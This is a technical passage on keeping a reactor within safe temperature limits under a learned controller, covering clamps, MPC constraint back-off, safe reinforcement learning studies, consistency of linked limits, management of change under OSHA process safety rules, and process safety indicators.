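permitted rise at the inlet = permitted rise at the outlet / process gain.

If the gain is 1.5 when the catalyst is old, raising the inlet by 5 °C moves the outlet from 390 °C to 397.5 °C, just below the 397.7 °C limit that applies without a fallback line. With the fallback line, the outlet can average at most 392.7 °C, so the clamp has to be much tighter.

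| Process gain | Outlet after a 5 °C rise at the inlet | Largest inlet rise for an average of 392.7 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 397.5 °C | 1.8 °C |
| 2 | 400 °C | 1.4 °C |
| 3 | 405 °C | 0.9 °C |
| 4 | 410 °C | 0.7 °C |

Fresh catalyst could raise the gain to 4, and the 5 °C clamp would then let the average outlet temperature reach the alarm limit.

The gain also rises with temperature, so it can change within the clamp's range. In a simple model, the reaction rate doubles every 11 °C, no heat escapes and the reactant never runs short. If the gain starts at 1.5, raising the inlet by 5 °C heats the outlet by 8.3 °C, compared with 7.5 °C if the gain stayed constant. Raising the inlet by 10 °C heats the outlet by 19 °C, and raising it by 15 °C heats the outlet by almost 40 °C. If the inlet rises by more than about 17 °C, the model has no steady temperature. In a real reactor the reactant would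 eventually run out, but perhaps only after the vessel had passed its design temperature.

A reactor's normal operating temperature can be close to the temperature at which a runaway begins. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (Durkin, Stolte and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated polymerisation reactor whose normal temperatures are 350 and 355 K, and a runaway begins at about 365 K.

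A clamp based on the highest gain leaves the controller almost no freedom to raise the temperature, and one based on the lowest gain may be unsafe. Alternatively, the learned controller can choose a target outlet temperature while a conventional loop adjusts the inlet to reach it. Engineers can then clamp the target at 392.7 °C, and the loop corrects for changes in gain. The loop must remain stable at the highest gain, where the outlet responds 2.7 times as strongly as at a gain of 1.5. The inlet setpoint still needs its own, wider clamp, because a thermometer that reads low would make the loop overheat the reactor.

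The clamp can be asymmetrical. It can let the controller cool the inlet by up to 20 °C but heat it by only a degree or two, with a limit on how fast the setpoint may fall.

### Back-off in model predictive control

Model predictive control can include a similar margin in its own calculation. Engineers give it a stricter limit than the real one, and the difference between the two is the constraint back-off. In stochastic model predictive control, the back-off follows from a chance constraint, such as

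P(T ≤ 410) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the permitted probability of exceeding the limit. If the prediction errors are normal with a standard deviation σ, this becomes

predicted T ≤ 410 − k_δ × σ,

where an error exceeds k_δ standard deviations with probability δ. For δ = 0.001, k_δ is 3.09, and with σ = 3 °C the prediction has to stay below 400.7 °C. That is 3 °C closer to the alarm than the crossing calculation allows.

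The result depends on whether δ applies to one step or to a whole period. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) contrasts individual constraints, which cover only the next state, with joint constraints, which cover the entire path. The traditional way to convert a joint constraint into individual ones is Boole's inequality, by which the chance that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their separate chances. Allowing each one-minute step a 5%/1,440 chance of crossing the limit therefore keeps the chance over a day of 1,440 steps to at most 5%. The reactor's limit is then 398.1 °C, within 0.1 °C of what Rice's formula gives for the same risk.

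With one-second steps, Boole's inequality lowers the limit to 395.4 °C, although the reactor has not changed, because it counts a one-minute excursion as 60 separate risks.

The same paper points out another weakness in the guarantee. Boole's inequality applies to a plan that the controller carries out to the end, but model predictive control makes a new plan at every step, so the actual chance of a violation is difficult to calculate. Engineers can estimate it by simulating the complete control loop many times, and increase the back-off until violations are rare enough.

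### Correcting a learned controller

Most learned controllers do not solve a constrained problem at each step, so engineers have to apply the back-off during training. They might penalise temperatures above 398 °C instead of the real limit of 410 °C, then test how often the finished controller exceeds 410 °C.

*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) includes such a test in its training method. After training, the method runs the controller on fresh simulated trajectories and calculates an upper confidence bound on the probability of each kind of violation. It accepts the controller only if every bound is within the permitted level, and otherwise returns "unresolved". Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs violate a limit takes about 300 simulated runs, all without a violation.

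Another approach corrects individual actions while the controller is running. *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (Bo, Agyeman and colleagues, 2023) uses a control invariant set, which is a set of states where there is always a permitted action that keeps the process in the set. A supervisor uses a model to predict the next state. If that state is outside the set, the supervisor corrects the action and the controller is trained further. The paper applies the method to a simulated chemical reactor.

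The set is stricter than an ordinary limit. An outlet at 409 °C is below the alarm, but if the catalyst upstream is already hotter, there may be no inlet setpoint that can keep the outlet below 410 °C. That state is outside the set even though no measurement has crossed a limit. The method assumes that engineers already know the set, but it is difficult to calculate for a complicated process. The supervisor's prediction also depends on its model.

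Durkin and colleagues correct actions with a learned cost model instead. For each of three tasks, they simulated 100 runs of conventional controllers with different tunings and trained controllers on this data alone. A separate neural network learned to predict the cost of an action in a given state. Its structure makes the predicted cost convex in the action, so a correction cannot get stuck in a false minimum. At each step, the system moves the controller's proposed action in the direction that lowers the predicted cost.

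A score of 0 matches the worst conventional run, and 100 matches the best. On the hardest task, a change of product grade, a controller that only imitated the data scored 4.7 without the correction and 66.9 with it. A stronger controller, trained by implicit Q-learning, improved only from 88.4 to 88.9. At start-up, the correction slightly lowered the stronger controller's average score, from 98.6 to 96.7, but raised its worst score from 72.7 to 81.1.

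These are measures of performance, and the paper does not report how often the controller violated constraints. The cost function is the distance from the setpoints, so the correction does not become more cautious near the runaway temperature. Durkin and colleagues suggest that the cost function could include limits. The simulated controller also acts only every 30 minutes. At 2 °C per minute, the example reactor would heat by 60 °C between actions.

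#### Violation rates in a simulated batch reactor

Brandner and Lucia (2025) report violation rates in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*. They simulated an industrial batch polymerisation reactor and compared two ways of using reinforcement learning. In the direct version, the controller set the feed and the cooling and heating temperatures itself. In the recipe version, it chose 14 parameters of a standard operating recipe, such as the reactor's target temperature, and conventional control loops carried out the recipe.

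Only 58 of the 288 direct controllers, which were trained with different settings, finished all 50 test batches, and only two of those kept constraint violations below 5% of the observed states. The best violated constraints in 1.54% of states, which would equal 135 hours a year in a plant that runs continuously. The three recipe controllers tested had no violations in the 50 batches, and their batches were on average more than an hour shorter than those of a fixed, manually tuned recipe.

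The comparison favours leaving fast corrections to conventional loops, as when the learned controller chooses only the outlet target. It does not prove that this is safe, because with no violations in fifty batches the true rate could still be as high as 6% of batches, at 95% confidence, and the real plant may differ from the simulator. Part of the difference may also come from training, since the direct controllers had trouble learning the task at all. Both versions used penalties in the reward to discourage violations, so the recipe version's better record came from its structure rather than a stricter constraint.

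### What the margin costs

Suppose the example reactor makes product worth $100,000 a day and each extra degree at the outlet adds 0.2% to that value. Each degree is then worth $73,000 a year, so the 5 °C for the fallback line costs $365,000 a year.

Steadier control could recover this. With a standard deviation of 1.5 °C instead of 3 °C, the fallback line would allow an average of 398.9 °C, a gain of 6.1 °C. If better screens cut the operator's response time from 10 minutes to 8, the alarm limit, the fallback line and the average could also rise by 4 °C, although the IOW would still limit the average to 400 °C.

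The company could also keep the average where it is and use the spare room to lower the alarm, which would give the operator more time. Mahoney and colleagues suggest moving an alarm closer to normal operation when its limit is far outside the usual range. At an average of 390 °C, an alarm at 402.3 °C would sound about once a month from ordinary variation and give the operator nearly 14 minutes, but the fallback line would also have to move down.

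Longer equipment life offsets some of the lost production. The wear formula used for the IOW gives a wall life of about 35 years at a steady 392.7 °C and 26 years at 398.9 °C.

The cost of shutdowns is a poor guide to the right margin. Moving the average from 392.7 °C to 398.9 °C would increase how often the outlet temperature rises toward the trip setting from 0.15 to 0.34 times a year. If the operator prevents nine in ten of these trips and each remaining trip costs $1 million, the extra shutdowns cost about $20,000 a year, far less than the extra production is worth. But with the alarm and the SIF as the only safeguards, the calculated frequency of a fatal accident would rise from 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per year. Both exceed the company's limit of 10⁻⁵. The company should add the safeguard that the LOPA already showed was needed before using any of the extra degrees.

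## Keeping the limits consistent as the plant changes

Most of the example reactor's limits depend on one another. The alarm limit follows from the trip setting, the fallback line is 5 °C below the alarm, and the learned controller's highest average temperature follows from the fallback line. Different departments usually keep these numbers in different files, so when one number changes, somebody has to remember to change the others.

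### How limits drift apart

Suppose a trip record shows that the outlet kept heating for 7.5 minutes after the SIF acted, instead of the 5 minutes in the design. The trip formula now gives 450 − (2 × 7.5) − 5 = 430 °C. The table shows what else has to change. The numbers are illustrative.

| Limit | Who keeps it, and where | Old value | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip setting | Safety engineers, in the SIS and its requirements specification | 435 °C | 430 °C |
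| Alarm limit | Control engineers, in the DCS and an alarm database | 410 °C | 405 °C |
| Fallback line | Control engineers, in the BPCS logic | 405 °C | 400 °C |
| Highest average for the learned controller | The controller's supplier, in its configuration and training files | 392.7 °C | 387.7 °C |
| Standard IOW (24-hour average) | Corrosion engineers, in the inspection plan | 400 °C | 400 °C |

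If the safety engineers change only the trip setting, the operator has 7.5 minutes to respond to the alarm instead of 10, and the control-room screen doesn't show this. If everybody makes the changes, running the reactor at its normal 390 °C will cause more than one false handover a month, so the production department has a reason to delay the changes.

Copies of a single limit can also differ. Hollifield gives the example of a trip setting with one value in an operating procedure, another in the design document and a third in the maintenance test procedure. In Chemical Processing's *Heed the Warning* (2012), Chris Stearns of the control-system supplier Honeywell describes separate control applications that hold conflicting limits for the same measurement.

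### Boundary management

The usual remedy is boundary management, in which a plant keeps all its limits in one controlled database and continuously compares the process with them. Much of the literature comes from companies that sell software for this. Hollifield sits on the ISA-18.2 committee but worked for a vendor, PAS, when he wrote about the method. He calls it effective without giving figures, though the steps are simple enough to judge without them.

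Engineers first collect the limits from design documents, equipment specifications, hazard analyses and operating procedures, and settle any contradictions. For each limit they record the value, the reason for it, its owner and the conditions under which it applies. Plants that have rationalized their alarms can add these records to the master alarm database, the controlled list of approved alarm settings.

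Software then reads the live settings at regular intervals and compares them with the database. A mismatch means somebody changed a setting without authorization or did not finish the paperwork. Some companies let the software write the approved value back immediately. That may be reasonable for an alarm limit, but the link to the SIS should be read-only. If the database is wrong, automatic correction will also keep undoing an engineer's repair.

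This comparison would miss the reactor's problem, since the old alarm limit of 410 °C still matches its own record. Chemical Processing suggests also checking limits against each other, for example to find an alarm set above its trip. But 410 °C is below 430 °C, so the reactor would pass that check as well. The database has to include the calculation that connects the two limits:

T_trip − T_alarm ≥ R × t + U = (2 × 10) + 5 = 25 °C.

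The actual difference is 20 °C, so the software can tell the alarm's owner that the limit needs attention.

The last step is to report excursions, when a variable goes outside a limit. Stearns recalls that plants which counted every excursion often found hundreds or thousands a month, most of them brief and already being corrected by the operator or the control system. He recommends filtering these out. The filter has to suit the limit, because ten minutes at 402 °C hardly affects the wall's life, while ten minutes above 440 °C requires an engineering assessment. Emerson prefers to base these reports on live measurements rather than the alarm log, which may not record an excursion if somebody has disabled the alarm.

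### Limits that depend on the operating mode

The reactor's limits so far are for full flow and the usual feed. Heat travels through the catalyst bed with the flow, so at half flow it takes about twice as long to reach the outlet. This adds about 4 minutes to both the SIF's response time and the operator's. A richer feed may increase the rate of rise. The table applies the same two formulas to each case, again with illustrative numbers.

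| Mode | Fastest rise | SIF response | Operator response | Trip setting | Alarm limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full flow, usual feed | 2 °C per minute | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 435 °C | 410 °C |
| Half flow, usual feed | 2 °C per minute | 9.2 minutes | 14 minutes | 427 °C | 394 °C |
| Full flow, richer feed | 2.5 °C per minute | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 432.5 °C | 402.5 °C |

At half flow the alarm limit is only 4 °C above the normal temperature, so the reactor would have to run cooler. The company could use the 427 °C trip setting in every mode, which is simple but gives up 8 °C all year. Alternatively, the SIS could switch settings based on its own flow meter, but this would add logic to test.

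Hollifield describes state-based alarming, in which software infers the mode from process conditions and loads the matching settings. A fault can make the software load the wrong settings. For example, if the flow meter sticks at its full-flow reading, the alarm will stay at 410 °C when it should be at 394 °C. It is safer to let the software tighten limits automatically but require an operator to confirm the mode before it loosens them. The learned controller should have no part in choosing the mode, for the same reason that it must not be able to change a trip setting.

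Start-up differs most from normal running. According to Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new 'Safety Digest'*, research by AIChE's Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) found process safety incidents five times more likely during start-up than in normal operation. A year of plant records may contain only one or two start-ups, so there is very little start-up data to train a controller on. Unless engineers have trained and tested it for start-up, the controller should stay off until the reactor has been steady for a set time.

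### When a limit changes under a learned controller

A model predictive controller reads its constraints at every step, so a new limit takes effect at the next calculation. A learned controller may have no input for limits. If engineers trained it with a penalty for temperatures above 398 °C, that limit influenced the whole learned rule, and editing a configuration file will not change the rule.

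One solution is to make the limit an input to the controller and vary it during training. If the engineers train the reactor's controller with alarm limits between 400 °C and 415 °C and test it across that range, it can run with the new limit of 405 °C without retraining. The half-flow limit of 394 °C is outside the range, so the BPCS should switch the controller off whenever the reactor runs at half flow.

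If the limit is not an input to the controller, the BPCS can still enforce a lower clamp on the controller's target. The controller may then perform badly in a different way, for example by keeping its target at the clamp for days because it was trained with a higher limit. The controller should stay off until engineers have tested it with the new clamp in the simulator.

The BPCS can read the new limit from the controlled database and pass it to the controller, so that the controller and the fallback logic always use the same number. The BPCS should reject any value above a fixed maximum, in case somebody types 450 instead of 405. If it loses contact with the database, it can keep the last approved value for a set time and then switch to conventional control.

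A tighter limit should apply as soon as the engineers approve it, but the target should come down gradually. Lowering the target by 5 °C in one step could make the controller cut the inlet temperature sharply and cause wrong-way behaviour.

### Management of change

Management of change is a formal review that a company carries out before it alters a plant. In the United States, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (29 CFR 1910.119, available on the government's eCFR site) requires this review for processes that contain more than set quantities of hazardous chemicals, such as 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of many flammable liquids.

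The rule requires an employer to keep written safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and to evaluate the consequences of going outside them. Operating procedures must cover each phase, including start-up and temporary operation, and explain how to correct or avoid a deviation. The employer must certify every year that the procedures are current.

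Before a change to the process's chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, the employer has to consider five things:

- the technical basis for the change
- its effect on safety and health
- any modifications to the operating procedures
- the time period for the change
- who must authorize it

The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before the changed process starts up. If the change alters the safe limits or other process safety information, the employer must update that information, and a modified facility needs a safety review before hazardous chemicals enter it.

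The rule does not mention learned controllers. The closest text, in a non-binding appendix (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), counts computer program revisions and alterations to alarms and interlocks as changes. It also includes new raw materials, production rates and catalysts, and changes in operating conditions to improve yield, which optimising controllers are designed to make.

The rule exempts only a "replacement in kind", which it defines as one that satisfies the design specification. A retrained controller probably doesn't qualify, even if it still keeps the outlet below the same limits, because a specification can't list what the controller will do in every unfamiliar state, and retraining may change that behavior. The rule is even harder to apply to a controller that keeps learning on the plant, because the employer has to review each change before making it.

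#### Changes without new equipment

A plant can also change without anyone altering the equipment. In November 1998, a storm cut the power at the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, a separate site from Tesoro's, leaving a coke drum, a tall vessel in which heavy oil solidifies, only about 7% full. Only the material near the drum's wall cooled, but the staff concluded that all the contents had, because sensors on the outside read about 110 °C, compared with 427 °C for a typical full drum. When workers opened the drum, hot oil vapour escaped and caught fire, killing six people.

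CSB's *Management of Change*, a 2001 bulletin, concludes that companies should review abnormal operating conditions in the same way as physical alterations. It adds that staff need well-defined limits for each task to recognise when a review is necessary. A learned controller that moves a unit into conditions where nobody has run it also creates a need for review, even if the equipment is unchanged. Leaving the controller envelope can trigger that review, because it is easy to detect.

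#### Which changes should reopen the hazard analysis

The rule requires employers to revalidate the hazard analysis at least every five years. A company that retrained its controller every three months would make 20 changes in that time. The appendix allows a checklist for minor, well-understood changes and suggests a hazard evaluation for complex ones. For the example reactor, the following changes should reopen the analysis.

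| Change | Why the old analysis may no longer hold |
|---|---|
| A higher outlet target or a looser clamp | More disturbances will reach the alarm and the trip |
| A higher alarm limit or trip setting | The operator or the SIF will have less time |
| Retraining, or a new reward, input or simulator | The controller's past record may no longer apply |
| Permission to write to another valve or setpoint | The controller can cause new kinds of upset |
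| A feed, catalyst or flow outside the training range | The controller may mishandle it |
| A looser or deleted fallback trigger | The controller may keep running after it has gone wrong |
| More demands than the LOPA assumed | The estimated accident frequency is too low |
| New evidence about a damage mechanism | An IOW may be wrong although the plant is the same |

Replacing a failed thermometer with one of the same model needs only a checklist. Tightening a limit within the tested range may need little more, if someone checks the limits that depend on it.

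Temporary changes need an end date. According to the appendix, they have caused a number of catastrophes and tend to become permanent. If an engineer widens a clamp for a start-up, the database can record when the permission expires, and the automatic comparison can report the clamp if it is still wide the next day.

### What to measure before and after

A company that switches on a learned controller needs to know whether the reactor has moved closer to its limits. API's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2021), known as RP 754, provides a ready set of indicators, sorted into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 count actual harm and releases, such as a fire that causes more than $100,000 of damage (Tier 1) or more than $2,500 (Tier 2). Tier 4 covers how well the management system works, for example whether staff follow the procedure for changes.

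Tier 3 counts challenges to the safeguards that stopped short of a Tier 1 or 2 event. Typical indicators listed in API (2024) are safe operating limit excursions, demands on safety systems, inspection results outside acceptable limits, and smaller releases. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022) includes demands that the safety system handled successfully, so a trip that worked still counts. It also treats loading the wrong software configuration into a DCS as a near miss, and loading the wrong version of a learned controller should count as one too.

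Companies define their own Tier 3 indicators, so the counts are unsuitable for comparing companies. In 2019, exida's *Don't Let Your Safe Operating Limits Leave You S-O-L (Out of Luck)* reported a survey of more than 150 safety practitioners that found many different ways of calculating and applying safe operating limits. These differences matter less when a company compares counts from the same reactor over time, as long as it uses the same limits throughout. If the project that installs the controller also raises the alarm limit, the engineers should count crossings of the old limit both before and after the change.

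They also need to count alarms on every variable the controller affects. A controller could steady the outlet temperature by adjusting the heater more, and the alarms would then appear on the heater.

#### A comparison for the reactor

Suppose the old controller held the outlet at an average of 390 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C. The learned controller halves the standard deviation to 1.5 °C, and the company uses the extra room to raise the average to 398.9 °C. The table shows a typical year under each controller, with the same illustrative disturbances as before. We treat the critical IOW limit of 440 °C as the safe operating limit and assume that the fallback line prevents none of the alarms.

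| Indicator | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Days with an average above the standard IOW of 400 °C | 0 | 0 |
| Life used by the wall, in days at 400 °C | 230 | 347 |
| Crossings of 405 °C | 7 | 34 |
| Alarms at 410 °C | 3 | 11 |
| Safe operating limit excursions | 0 | 0 |
| Demands on the SIF | 0 | 0 |

The outlet would now rise towards the trip setting 0.34 times a year instead of 0.1. An engineer who looked only at the standard deviation, the IOW and the trips would miss this increase and call the project a complete success. If the operator stops nine in ten of these rises, demands on the SIF increase from 0.01 to 0.034 a year. There is a 96% chance that both years pass without a demand, so the engineer can learn almost nothing about the change from the two zeros.

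The alarms give stronger evidence, with 3 before the change and 11 after. If the true alarm rate had stayed the same, 3 or fewer of the 14 would have come before the change only about 3% of the time. The company would have to wait more than 300 years before and after the change to collect as many demands on the SIF.

The change shows up even sooner in crossings of 405 °C. The new controller would cause eight or nine in its first three months, more than the old one caused in a year. But about 12 of the 34 crossings in a year come from ordinary variation, which almost never leads to a trip. Engineers should therefore treat this count as an early warning and check what caused the crossings before drawing conclusions about risk.

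Near-limit counts can also be misleadingly low, because a learned controller that hides growing faults may reduce the number of alarms. Recording how fast the outlet reading was rising when each alarm sounded would help reveal such cases.

The two years may differ for reasons unrelated to the controller, such as a new feed supplier or fresher catalyst. The engineers can compare events per operating hour within each mode and attribute any alarm soon after a handover to the learned controller. Alternating the two controllers weekly for several months would be a better test, because both would run under similar conditions.

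Reports that people write by hand need separate treatment. CCPS notes that near-miss reports often increase at first when a company improves its reporting, and regards this as a good sign. If the controller project includes training operators to report problems, the number of reports could rise even if the reactor runs no closer to its limits.

### Checking the SIF's design assumptions

Every demand on a SIF tests the assumptions behind its design. Hollifield says that plants are supposed to compare the actual demand rate and response time with the design figures after a trip, but often overlook this.

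Suppose the design assumes one demand in 100 years. Five years without a trip would be likely even if the true rate were several times higher. But if the assumption is right, the chance of a trip within five years is only 5%, so a single genuine trip is a good reason to reopen the LOPA. CCPS's examples refer to a valid signal, so a trip caused by a faulty thermometer should be counted separately as spurious.

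A trip also provides a measurement of the response time, such as the 7.5 minutes that lowered the example's trip setting to 430 °C.

Hollifield also suggests that comparing actual and assumed demand rates can often justify longer intervals between SIF tests, which would save money. But for a SIF that is expected to act once in a century, a single plant will never have enough data to show that the true rate is lower.
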